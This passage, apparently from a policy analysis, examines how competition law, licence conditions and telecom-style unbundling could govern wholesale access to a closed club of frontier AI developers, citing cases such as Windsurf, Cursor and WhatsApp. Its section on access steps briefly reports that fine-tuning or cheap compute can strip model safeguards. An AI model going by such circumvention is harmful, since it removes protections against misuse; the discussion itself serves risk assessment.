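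A legal bar on entry would make it much easier to prove that a frontier model cannot be duplicated. The publisher in *Bronner* lost partly because the court saw no technical, legal or economic obstacle that made a second delivery network unreasonably difficult to set up. A rule against new frontier developers is a legal obstacle, so a downstream firm could cite it without having to prove that training a model would cost too much.

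The firm would still have to show that it had no substitute. If one of three licensees turns it away, it can try the other two, or use an open-weight model for work that does not need a frontier model. The bar on entry therefore helps the firm's claim most when every licensee refuses or all offer the same unworkable terms. A ban on open-weight models would strengthen the claim by removing another substitute.

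Courts disagree about how much it matters that a facility owes its position to the state. In *Hecht v. Pro-Football* (1977), an American appeals court held that a jury could treat Washington's publicly owned RFK Stadium as an essential facility, after the resident football team's lease kept out a proposed competitor. But in *Trinko*, the Supreme Court gave no weight to the exclusive local franchise under which Verizon's network had grown.

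European judges have been more receptive. Lithuania's state railway tore up 19 kilometres of track that a customer might have used to switch to a Latvian railway. In 2020 the EU's General Court reasoned that *Bronner* protects the incentive to invest, which matters little when a company inherited a state monopoly over publicly funded track. The Court of Justice upheld the result on appeal in 2023, mainly because destroying track differs from refusing to share it. Frontier licensees fall between these cases, since private investors paid for the models but the state would keep competitors out. The reasoning about public funding would apply least well to a model trained before the club closed.

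A legal duty to give access weakens antitrust claims in the United States but strengthens them in Europe. Under *Trinko*, an American antitrust claim is weaker if a regulator can already order access. The statute in that case expressly preserved antitrust law, but the Court held that it preserved only claims that antitrust law already recognised. American drafters should therefore assume that their access rule will replace antitrust claims. In Europe, Zapata Sevilla explains, the 2021 *Slovak Telekom* judgment removed the strict *Bronner* conditions where the law already requires a company to give access. Zapata Sevilla concludes that legislators should hold back from mandating access, because it would make abuse too easy to find. For a club that governments have closed, making abuse easier to find is arguably an advantage.

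### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In the most recent European cases, AI companies are the ones seeking access, because they want to reach users through WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its business terms to exclude rival general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business API, leaving only Meta AI. Italy's competition authority had been investigating Meta AI's place in WhatsApp since July. It widened the case in November and in December ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy. The legal blogger escadas, in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, argued that *Android Auto* already prohibited the ban because Meta had built the API for other businesses.

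The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December, and in March Meta readmitted the rivals for a fee. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Commission extended its case to Italy in April, when it provisionally found the fee equivalent to a ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms within five working days or face fines of up to 10 per cent of annual turnover (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026).

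Competition law can therefore produce an order in about eight months, but a frontier developer may replace its main model in that time. The Meta case was also unusually favourable to the regulator because Meta had withdrawn existing access, which the law firm Steptoe notes is more likely to breach European law than refusing access from the start. A licensee that had never offered its newest model to outsiders would be in a stronger position than Meta.

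The Commission also avoided having to set a price, because access had been free before October 2025 and it could restore those terms. Meta objected that some of the world's largest companies would now use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay (quoted in Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Developers already charge for frontier models, so an authority that rejected a licensee's price would have to set a different one, which competition authorities seldom like doing.

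Temporary orders are rare and can fail on appeal. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* counts only one earlier use of the Commission's current power, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Under the older rules, according to Steptoe, a court suspended the Commission's 2001 order against IMS Health, a pharmaceutical data company, within months. Meta said it would appeal the order against it. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The Commission still has to prove the abuse to the full standard of proof in its main investigation.

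### Statutes for a class of companies

A statute can define which companies it covers, so that the regulator doesn't have to prove they are dominant. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) lists "core platform services", such as search engines and operating systems, and places duties on the very large companies that provide them, called gatekeepers. The European Commission proposed the Act in December 2020, and the first gatekeepers had to comply in March 2024. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that individual competition cases would have taken significantly longer and cost more, although the Commission was judging its own law.

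As of that April review, the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers and 23 services, none of them a general-purpose AI model. Steptoe found that none of the DMA's duties fitted Meta's conduct, even though WhatsApp is a designated service. Many respondents wanted the Act to cover AI fully. The Commission declined to propose an amendment but left open whether some AI services might qualify as virtual assistants, a category the Act already includes. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, warns in its white paper that new AI companies escape the Act, however large they become, if their applications fit none of its categories.

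Designation as a virtual assistant would do little for a contract-review firm. The category describes a product that answers a user's requests, such as a consumer chatbot, and fits poorly with the API through which a developer sells model use to other businesses. The DMA's explicit duty to offer FRAND terms covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission is also investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Designating them might affect the marketplaces where businesses buy models, but it would not oblige a developer to sell through them.

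The Act can still help AI companies that depend on an existing gatekeeper. Hausfeld reports that on 16 July 2026 the Commission specified how Google must give competing AI assistants equal access to Android features. Google has until August 2027 to put most of the measures in place, so even with a statute already in force, working access can take another year.

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have imposed similar duties in the United States. It would have barred the largest online platforms from favouring their own products, applying terms unequally or restricting business users' access to features that the platforms' own products use, where this materially harmed competition. It would have allowed a defence for protecting safety, privacy and security. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on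 it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2023, but it did not pass.

The bill would fit a frontier club badly. Its size thresholds were designed for companies such as Amazon and Google, and it defined a platform mainly in terms of user content, online commerce and search. It might not have covered a specialised developer that sold mainly through an API. The bill also did not cap prices. The draft AI neutrality law addresses model developers directly, but no legislature has enacted it.

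### A duty written into the licence

Under a licence condition, the company accepts the duty in return for permission to operate, so a complainant has to show only that the licence contained the duty and that the licensee broke it. There is no need to define a market, measure market shares or prove that a model is indispensable. This suits a club whose members may each be too small to count as a monopolist. The duty can also apply from the first day, before any downstream firm has gone out of business.

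Britain used a licence condition when it privatised its telephone monopoly. British Telecom's 1984 licence required it to connect its network with that of Mercury, its new competitor, and let the telecommunications regulator set the terms if the two could not agree. They did not, and the regulator set the terms in 1985 without Mercury first having to win a competition case.

American nuclear law offers a closer parallel, because one agency both licensed plants for safety and reviewed their effect on competition. From 1970, the Atomic Energy Act required the agency to ask whether a new plant would create or maintain a situation "inconsistent with the antitrust laws". The agency could attach conditions without waiting for a proven violation. It required Alabama Power, for example, to offer a rural electric cooperative a share of its Farley plant. A federal appeals court upheld this in 1982,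 but the dispute had begun in the early 1970s. Congress ended these reviews for new applications in 2005. To avoid similar delays, a frontier licence should contain a standard access duty from the outset, without requiring a separate finding about each applicant.

The licence route still needs legislation. An agency can attach only the conditions that its founding statute allows, and a court might strike down a price or access rule if the statute mentioned only safety. American courts have become less willing to let agencies read broad powers into vague language. The statute should therefore expressly authorise competition conditions and let the regulator revise them after a hearing. Governments can ask the most of companies before closing the club, while the companies still want the protection. Once a licensee has invested, it can resist new duties by arguing that they change the bargain.

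A multilateral licence adds a harder problem, because each country's courts will interpret the agreed wording unless the agreement gives a common body the last word. One court might treat a downstream firm and the licensee's own product team as similar customers, while another might not. The EU prevents this with a common court. In *Android Auto*, Italian judges referred their questions to the Court of Justice, whose answer binds courts in all 27 member states. A club that included the United States, Britain and Japan would have no equivalent court.

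A downstream firm might also have nowhere to sue. If a Japanese firm lost access to an American licensee's model, a Japanese court might lack jurisdiction over the licensee, while an American court might hold that the agreement gave the firm no right to sue. The firm could ask its government to complain to the licensee's government, but that is slow. In August 2000 the United States challenged Mexico at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over the prices that Telmex, Mexico's dominant telephone company, charged to connect international calls. A WTO panel largely agreed in 2004, and its ruling bound Mexico rather than Telmex.

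Member governments could close part of this gap without creating an international regulator by putting identical conditions in every licence and requiring licensees to accept arbitration with downstream firms from any member country. A treaty requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. But two panels could interpret the same condition differently, and no higher court would settle which was right.

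## Writing the duty not to discriminate

Whichever legal route governments choose, drafters have to specify which differences in treatment are unlawful. They can start from today's AI market, where developers have already cut off several customers with ties to a rival.

### Cut-offs since 2025

Windsurf makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose among many developers' models. Its annual revenue had reached about $100 million by April 2025. Anthropic had launched a competing tool, Claude Code, that February. In early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Later that month Anthropic released its Claude 4 models and gave Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot direct access at launch but not Windsurf, according to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025). On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive announced that Anthropic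 was withdrawing nearly all its direct supply of older Claude models. *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models* (Blumberg, 2025) reports that Windsurf had less than five days' notice.

Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition bought the company, complains that Windsurf had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity" and that other hosts could not replace the lost supply in time. Free users lost the affected models unless they connected their own Anthropic accounts, and Windsurf offered them Google's Gemini at a discount. Anthropic's spokesperson spoke of reserving capacity for lasting partnerships. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said more directly that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025)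 reports that Kaplan also cited limited computing power.

Later events suggest that Windsurf's ownership mattered more than Anthropic's shortage of computing power. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and in mid-July Cognition, the maker of Devin, announced that it was buying the rest of the company. Two days later Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude again, though the shortage probably had not ended that week.

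Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025. It objected that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in breach of its terms, according to the Wired report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI replied that it had been doing industry-standard benchmarking and safety work (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic said it would still allow access for those two purposes, according to American Bazaar, so the companies disagreed mainly about what else OpenAI had been doing.

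In January 2026 Anthropic blocked staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through Cursor, an Anthropic customer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu passed on Cursor's explanation that this was "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors". Wu expected the block to reduce productivity but also to push xAI to build its own coding product, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding*.

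By August SpaceX owned both xAI and Cursor, for which it had paid $60 billion. In May, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) had warned in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that the two would have reason to favour each other under one owner. But a supplier, OpenAI, acted first. On 28 August it gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest their contract allowed, that it would stop supplying it on 12 November. It also said it would not provide its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026) describes the decision as an escalation of the long feud between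 Musk and Altman.

Cursor said OpenAI accounted for only about 5 per cent of its traffic, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Cut Cursor's Access Over Just 5% of Its Usage* (2026). Cursor also had its own model, Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July. Forkast reports that Anthropic added computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, less than eight months after blocking xAI's staff from using Claude there.

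In each case, an open market limited the harm because another developer was willing to sell. In a club of three, a second refusal would leave a downstream firm with one supplier. Existing European rules on switching cloud providers would not help. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that they protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers whom a provider drops.

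All three leading developers restrict rivals in their terms, though Anthropic's clause goes furthest. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* compared the terms in March 2026. Google bars customers from using its services to "develop models that compete with the Services", and OpenAI bars them from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic also forbids using Claude "to build a competing product or service". Read literally, that clause would have let Anthropic cut off a contract-review firm on the day in February 2026 when Anthropic released its own legal tools.

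### A sample statute, clause by clause

The most complete draft of a duty against such conduct is the sample statute for the US Congress in *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026). Its central rule is modelled on section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which governs telephone companies. The rule bars providers of foundation models from any "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers. It covers prices, discounts and free trials, as well as access, speed, reliability, rate limits (caps on how many requests a customer may send in a given time) and the model versions each customer can use. If it didn't cover versions, a developer could keep supplying a rival with last year's model.

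The next clause extends the rule to customers that the provider owns, has invested in or partners with, and to customers that have invested in the provider. Ramzanali and Rajan give the example of Harvey, a legal start-up that uses OpenAI's models and took money from OpenAI's start-up fund. No law now stops OpenAI from favouring Harvey over other legal start-ups. An investment doesn't guarantee favour, however. The same fund led an $8 million round in Cursor's maker in 2023.

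This clause has a gap in the case that matters most, a provider's use of its own models. It refers to "customers" that the provider owns or operates, but the team that makes Claude Code is part of Anthropic and buys nothing, so a lawyer could argue that it is not a customer. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly mean to cover a provider's own uses, so the clause should state that every use of a model in the licensee's own commercial products counts as a sale to a customer. Internal research and safety testing can stay outside the rule until the licensee puts the model into a product.

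The statute then bans five specific practices. The first is bundling model access with a product that the model does not need. This ban is meant to prevent tying, but its wording covers far more and might make an ordinary subscription that combines a chatbot with a coding tool illegal. A narrower rule would let licensees sell bundles as long as they also sold model access separately, and the difference between the bundle's price and the separate price of access covered the cost of the other products.

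A provider also may not favour its affiliates when computing power is short. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that a large cloud company had given a model developer it partnered with priority over a start-up for access to leading chips. In the Windsurf case, this clause would have covered any preference for Claude Code. Windsurf would have had to rely on the general rule to challenge a preference for Cursor or Devin, because Anthropic had no known stake in either.

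A provider also may not charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once. A long contract can have the same effect without any fee. Suppose a customer promises to spend $10 million a year in return for a 20 per cent discount, and a rival licensee wants $4 million of that work. The customer owes the $10 million anyway, so the rival would have to do the work for nothing. If the licence let the first supplier withdraw the discount but not collect the unspent minimum, the $6 million of work that stayed with it would cost the customer $7.5 million, and the rival could win the other work with any price below $2.5 million.

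The fourth ban concerns data. A developer that handles every request from a downstream firm can learn which features are popular and how the firm instructs the model. The statute forbids using such non-public business information to compete with the app it came from. A regulator would struggle to prove that the developer had this purpose, and the ban would still let a developer use what it learned from one contract-review firm against another. A regulator could more easily check a rule that kept the information from the developer's product teams but let its safety staff read requests for signs of misuse.

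The last ban stops a provider from making customers accept any of the other four practices, such as a switching fee, as a condition of access.

Finally, providers must publish all their prices and discounts, their policies on denying service, and their rules on quality and priority. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that regulated companies in America historically had to file a public list of prices, called a tariff, and could charge only those prices. Publication lets a small customer discover that a larger one pays less, but it also lets licensees watch each other's prices, which may help them collude.

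The statute sets no price level, so a licensee could comply by charging everyone, including its own contract-review team, the $9 that drove the downstream firm out of business in the earlier example. It also sets no minimum notice for ending supply and no market-power threshold. It defines a foundation model as a component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs, which also describes a spam filter or a spreadsheet's trend line. A two-person company selling either online might therefore have to publish every discount, unless it fell within the exceptions, which mainly concern security and crime.

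Ramzanali and Rajan deliberately left out a threshold to avoid the procedure in the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, under which two agencies would first have had to designate each company. A club licence avoids the problem more simply, since the duty can apply to licensees. But it would also have to cover the cloud marketplaces that resell licensed models. Otherwise a licensee could treat every customer fairly while Amazon or Microsoft, both investors in model developers, favoured some of them.

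### Who is similarly situated

Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their rule would have barred Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but this conclusion depends on a term they leave undefined. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same situation as an independent one, and a judge might have agreed.

In telephone cases, American courts apply section 202 in three steps: whether two services are alike, whether the company treats their buyers differently, and whether the difference is reasonable. The company has to justify the difference at the third step, which helps a small customer that cannot see its supplier's costs. But what counts as reasonable depends on the market. In 2003 a federal appeals court accepted that Verizon Wireless could give better deals to customers who haggled, largely because other customers could switch to a competitor. Licensees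 would make the same argument, so the drafters should state that competition among club members does not excuse discrimination.

The text of the duty could list the grounds on which a licensee may treat customers differently. Reasonable grounds are the cost of serving the customer, the volume and timing of its use, the length of its contract, the risk that it will not pay, and its safety status under the licence. The text should expressly rule out three other grounds: who owns the customer, its choice of other suppliers, and whether its product competes with the licensee's.

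On that definition Windsurf would win easily, because only its expected owner had changed. OpenAI's case is different because a company that builds its own frontier model does not depend on a competitor's, so excluding model development from the duty would do little harm. Licensees could then keep clauses like Google's and OpenAI's, which forbid customers to build competing models, but would have to delete Anthropic's ban on competing products. Anthropic could also have kept blocking xAI's model developers in Cursor, provided it did not penalise Cursor for having served them. An exception for benchmarking and safety evaluation would be worth keeping, since licensees may find faults in each other's models.

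Cursor is the hardest case because it is a downstream firm owned by SpaceX, a rival developer. OpenAI has a legitimate worry that SpaceX could use the OpenAI outputs Cursor handles for distillation. But a general exemption for customers owned by rivals would gradually make the duty ineffective. Each time a licensee bought an application, the other licensees could cut it off, and its users would lose their choice of models. A better rule would let OpenAI demand audits, separate accounts and a ban on passing outputs to SpaceX's model developers, and let it end supply if Cursor broke those conditions. Past breaches by sister companies would justify stricter conditions but not an immediate refusal. This rule's weakness is that distillation is hard to detect, so OpenAI might learn of a breach only after a competing model had benefited from it.

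### Which discounts and service tiers survive

A licensee can treat customers equally and still charge different prices for different tiers of service. Ramzanali and Rajan would allow this as long as the tiers do not themselves discriminate unreasonably. For example, a licensee might charge half price for work that can wait until its servers are idle overnight. Any customer can choose that tier, and the lower price reflects a lower cost.

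Volume discounts need more care, because a licensee can set the threshold so high that only its own product or a favoured partner reaches it. American railway regulators faced the same problem, and for decades they accepted lower freight rates for a full carload, which many shippers could fill, but generally refused them for a full trainload, which only the largest could fill. A licence could similarly require that a discount reflect a real saving and that several unaffiliated customers be able to qualify for it.

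A dispute over Anthropic's subscriptions shows how the cost test would work. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate plans with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". In May Anthropic let those tools back onto paid plans, but with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic argued that its own tools reuse text the model has already processed and so need less computing.

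If that is true, some difference in price is fair. Suppose a month of typical work costs the licensee $60 through its own tool and $90 through an outside one. A $30 surcharge reflects the extra cost, while a $100 surcharge or a ban would be discrimination. An outside tool that reduced its cost to $60 should carry no surcharge. The rule should therefore refer to how much computing a tool uses rather than who made it.

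Price is a poor way to share out computing power during a shortage if the licensee's own products are among the bidders, because whatever they bid stays within the company. Sharing in proportion to recent use avoids this. Suppose a licensee can supply 100 units, its own product needs 60, and three outside customers need 20 each. Equal treatment gives everyone five sixths of what they need. If the licensee serves its own product first, each outside customer gets only two thirds. Recent use is a better basis than current requests, which customers would inflate. But a rule based only on past use would leave nothing for new firms, so the licence should reserve some capacity for them.

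### Detecting slower service with test requests

A customer notices at once when a supplier closes its account, but may not notice when the supplier slightly delays answers or substitutes a cheaper model under the same name. Ramzanali and Rajan call throttling "less detectable" than a cut-off, and their statute includes no method for detecting it.

Testing for discrimination has a precedent in broadband. In 2007 the Associated Press tried to transfer copies of the King James Bible over several networks to test whether the American internet provider Comcast was interfering with file sharing. The transfers failed or stalled on Comcast's network. The Federal Communications Commission ruled against the company the next year, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 2010 because the agency lacked legal authority. Drafters who want regulators to be able to act on test results should put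 the duty and the power to enforce it in the same law.

For AI models, a regulator could send matching requests at the same moments from two customers' accounts and compare speed, error rates and the quality of the answers. Ordinary variation means that it needs many requests. If response times have a standard deviation of 2 seconds and the regulator wants to detect an average delay of a quarter of a second, the number of requests it needs from each account is roughly

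2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 ÷ 0.25)² ≈ 1,000.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real delay. Detecting a difference in quality takes more work. To detect a fall in the task completion rate from 80 to 78 per cent, the regulator would need about 6,500 tasks from each account. At $2 a task, testing both accounts would cost $26,000, which is very little compared with the revenue at stake.

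The tests could still mislead. Repeating an identical request may produce a faster answer because the server can reuse earlier work, so the regulator should vary the wording and alternate which account goes first. It should also match the accounts' location and service tier. A licensee that recognised the test accounts could treat them well and slow everyone else, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly during emissions tests. The safest course is to hide the test requests in the ordinary traffic of downstream firms that agree to take part.

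The regulator cannot easily use outside tests to compare the service those firms receive with the service the licensee's own products receive, because the products' requests may never pass through the public API. The licence should therefore require the licensee to record each request's waiting time, model version and computing allocation. The records need not include the request's content. The regulator can check them against its own test requests, since it knows when it sent each one and how long the answer took.

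### Separating models from applications

A simpler rule would bar licensees from selling applications at all. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this structural separation easier to administer, because the regulator only has to establish that a company is in the forbidden business. A regulator enforcing non-discrimination must audit conduct or wait for complaints, and a downstream firm may be afraid to report the supplier it depends on. Their leading candidate for separation is cloud computing, and they suggest non-discrimination and equal-access rules for foundation models and their APIs.

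Their historical example, the Hepburn Act of 1906, barred American railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. This simple rule became complicated in 1909, when the Supreme Court allowed railways to keep carrying coal from companies whose shares they owned, and the government spent years in court over such arrangements. In AI, the boundary between a model and the products built on it would also move. Models can already search the web and run code, and a developer that adds such abilities to its API has arguably built half of a coding tool.

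Separation would not have prevented the cut-offs either. Even without Claude Code, Anthropic would have competed with OpenAI to sell models, and Kaplan would have had the same reason not to supply a company that OpenAI was buying. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that a separated company can still pick its customers or charge prohibitive prices, and they recommend combining separation with a non-discrimination duty. The drafters would still have to solve most of the same problems.

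Efficiency is another reason to let licensees sell applications. Brookings argues against a ban because developers bring unusual skills and resources to fields such as coding. Application revenue also helps pay for training. Separating development from application sales can also raise prices by adding a second profit margin. In the earlier market, where demand is 100 − Q and each unit costs 20, colluding licensees that sold directly to users would charge 60. If they had to sell through a single downstream firm with no other costs, they would still charge 60, and the firm would add its own margin and charge 80. Sales would halve, and total profit would fall from 1,600 to 1,200. Competition among many downstream firms would remove the second margin, but Brookings reports that three companies, including Anthropic, hold over 70 per cent of the market for AI coding tools.

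Britain tried an arrangement between the two in 2005, when its telephone company, BT, agreed to put its local network into a separate division, Openreach. Openreach had to supply BT's retail business and its rivals with the same products, at the same prices and through the same ordering systems. A licensee could similarly make its application teams buy model access through the public API. Any slowdown would affect those teams along with everyone else, but they would lose some of the benefit of working closely with the people who train the model.

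BT's rivals were not satisfied, and in 2016 the regulator, Ofcom, found that Openreach still had an incentive to make decisions in BT's interest, particularly about investment. The next year BT agreed to make Openreach a legally separate company. For a licensee, the equivalent of an investment decision is choosing what to train the next model to do. A licensee could give every customer the same access on the same day and still favor itself by training the model to work best with its own coding tool.

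## Deciding what wholesale access must include

Drafters have to specify what wholesale access includes, because a duty to treat customers alike does not determine what a licensee must sell them. A licensee would meet that duty even if it let nobody, including its own product teams, adapt its model. Wholesale access could extend as far as the model's weights (its trained parameters).

### Six steps from API use to the weights

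| Step | What the downstream firm gains | Competition it permits | Control the licensee loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| API use | Answers to use in its own product | Between applications | Its free choice of customers |
| Resale under another brand | A model service to sell as its own | On retail price and support | Direct contact with the final user |
| Fine-tuning | A version trained further on its own examples | On quality in a speciality | Some certainty about how the model behaves |
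| Dedicated copy in the licensee's secure facility | Reserved capacity and a version that does not change | On speed, reliability and privacy | Freedom to alter or retire the model, and perhaps sight of requests |
| Right to distil | A smaller model that it owns | With the licensee's cheaper models | Control over copied abilities |
| The weights | The model itself | With the licensee's whole model business | Everything, permanently |

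Frontier AI developers already sell API access as their normal product. A licensee required to supply it could still monitor requests, refuse some of them and cut off a customer who misused the model.

Resale puts another company between the licensee and the person making the request. A bank's fraud team and a fraudster may look alike to the licensee if both use the same reseller, so the reseller would have to pass on an identifier for each user and carry out any customer checks the licence required. Resale also benefits competition fairly little, because a reseller cannot improve the model and so competes only over the part of the retail price that covers marketing, billing and support.

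Fine-tuning lets a downstream firm offer something different. A contract-review company could upload thousands of contracts with its lawyers' corrections, and the licensee would train a version of its model on them and run it on its own servers. But further training can undo a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Even harmless examples weakened the safeguards somewhat. Later models may resist better, but a licensee should be free to test each tuned version before putting it into service.

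A dedicated copy of the model would protect a downstream firm against throttling and unannounced model changes. The weights would stay in the licensee's building, on machines reserved for one customer. If the customer held the encryption keys, the licensee could not read the requests, so the licence would have to require automatic monitoring inside the facility. The licence should also let the licensee replace a copy if it finds a dangerous flaw in it.

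Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, is hard to place in this order because any API customer can attempt it. A right to distil would therefore stop the licensee from forbidding this use of answers the customer had already bought, but would not require the licensee to hand over anything new.

Handing over the weights would remove nearly every control at once. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that anyone can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computing. Each recipient would also be another target for anyone trying to steal the weights.

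The licensee can reverse the first four steps by closing an account or switching off a copy, but it cannot reverse distillation or the transfer of weights. A regulator could therefore order the first four while a dispute was still in progress, and should never order the last two provisionally.

### Unbundling the telephone network

Telephone regulators faced a similar choice about what access must include. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 required incumbent local telephone companies to connect their networks with those of newcomers, sell them retail services at a wholesale discount for resale, and lease them individual parts of the network (called unbundling). The most important part was the local loop, the copper wire from the telephone exchange to a customer's home.

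A newcomer could lease the loop and connect it to its own switching equipment. It could also lease the loop, the switch and everything else as one package, called the "platform", and run a telephone company while owning almost no network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider whether lacking a given part would impair a newcomer, and it interpreted that test generously. The Supreme Court rejected the FCC's first list in 1999 because it set no real limit on what newcomers could lease, and a federal appeals court rejected much of a later version in 2004.

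By the end of 2004, newcomers were serving roughly 17 million lines through the platform. The FCC then withdrew the rule that required incumbents to offer it, with a transition that ended in March 2006. AT&T, then a long-distance company and one of the platform's largest users, had already stopped seeking new household customers, and an incumbent bought it in 2005. Competition that depended on the widest form of leasing largely disappeared once the rule ended.

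The European Union required incumbents to unbundle their loops from January 2001. A newcomer could lease the whole loop or only the frequencies that carry broadband. Many national regulators added bitstream access, in which the incumbent runs the broadband connection and the newcomer sells it. The economist Martin Cave gave this policy its best-known rationale, the "ladder of investment". Newcomers would start with resale or bitstream, use the revenue to install equipment in exchanges, and eventually build their own lines. Regulators would encourage them to move up by raising the price of the lower rungs or withdrawing them.

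### What the studies of unbundling found

American economists disagreed about the effect of cheap leasing on investment. Crandall, Ingraham and Singer (2004), in *Do Unbundling Policies Discourage CLEC Facilities-Based Investment?*, compared states and found that newcomers built fewer lines of their own where leasing was cheap. Willig and colleagues (2002), in *Stimulating Investment and the Telecommunications Act of 1996*, found that incumbents invested more where leasing was cheap, apparently because competition spurred them. AT&T, which was leasing lines itself, submitted that work to the FCC. Both results can be true, since one concerns newcomers and the other incumbents. But states did not set their leasing prices at random, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the rule.

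In *Did Mandatory Unbundling Achieve Its Purpose?*, Hausman and Sidak (2005) found little sign that leasing had led newcomers to build their own networks in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany and New Zealand. Bacache, Bourreau and Gaudin (2014) tested the same idea on 15 European countries in *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures*. They found weak evidence that newcomers moved from bitstream to leased loops, and none that they moved from leased loops to building their own networks.

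The largest European study of investment is *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012), which covers more than 70 operators in 20 countries over ten years. It allows for the possibility that regulation and investment affect each other. It found that stricter access rules were associated with lower investment, both by individual companies and across the industry. It also found that regulators granted more access where incumbents had invested more, which gives an incumbent that expects this a reason to invest less. For AI, this is an argument for fixing the scope of access when the licence is granted, so that a licensee does not face wider duties because it has built a better model.

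Britain provides the best evidence in favour of unbundling. Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015), in *Unbundling the Incumbent*, used local data to compare areas that newcomers had entered with areas they had not. Entry raised the share of people with broadband only in the early years, but it kept improving the quality of service, because newcomers installed their own equipment and offered faster connections than the incumbent. Competition from cable, which the access rules did not cover, improved both take-up and quality. Harvard's Berkman Center, in *Next Generation Connectivity* (2010), viewed access rules more favourably, concluding from country comparisons that they had played a central part in most of the countries with the best broadband. The British study deserves more weight, because it compared areas under one national policy.

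Much of this research is about whether leasing leads newcomers to build their own networks. The results are disappointing, but they are no objection to wholesale access in AI, because a closed club would forbid newcomers from building their own frontier models. The finding about quality is more relevant. British newcomers improved the service because they controlled some of the equipment, whereas a pure reseller could have changed little except the price. In AI, the closest equivalents to that control are fine-tuning and dedicated copies of a model.

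The findings on incumbents' investment are a more serious warning, though a frontier model lasts for months rather than the decades a copper loop does. In 2003 the FCC exempted most new fibre lines to homes from unbundling, and Verizon began a large fibre programme soon afterwards. Verizon was also losing customers to cable, so the exemption may not have been the cause. A licence could include a similar but temporary exemption by requiring API access from the day of commercial release but fine-tuning access only some months later. The delay should also apply to the licensee's own application teams, or it would give them the head start that the non-discrimination duty is meant to prevent.

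### Mobile networks, where the state also limits entry

Mobile telephony is a closer parallel because a mobile network needs radio spectrum, which governments license to only a few operators. Firms without spectrum can become mobile virtual network operators, which buy capacity wholesale and sell it under their own brands.

In 2006 Spain's regulator required all three network operators to supply virtual operators on reasonable terms. It had found the three jointly dominant, although they competed with one another. A competition authority would need the same finding against a club of three licensees, and the Spanish case shows that a regulator can make one.

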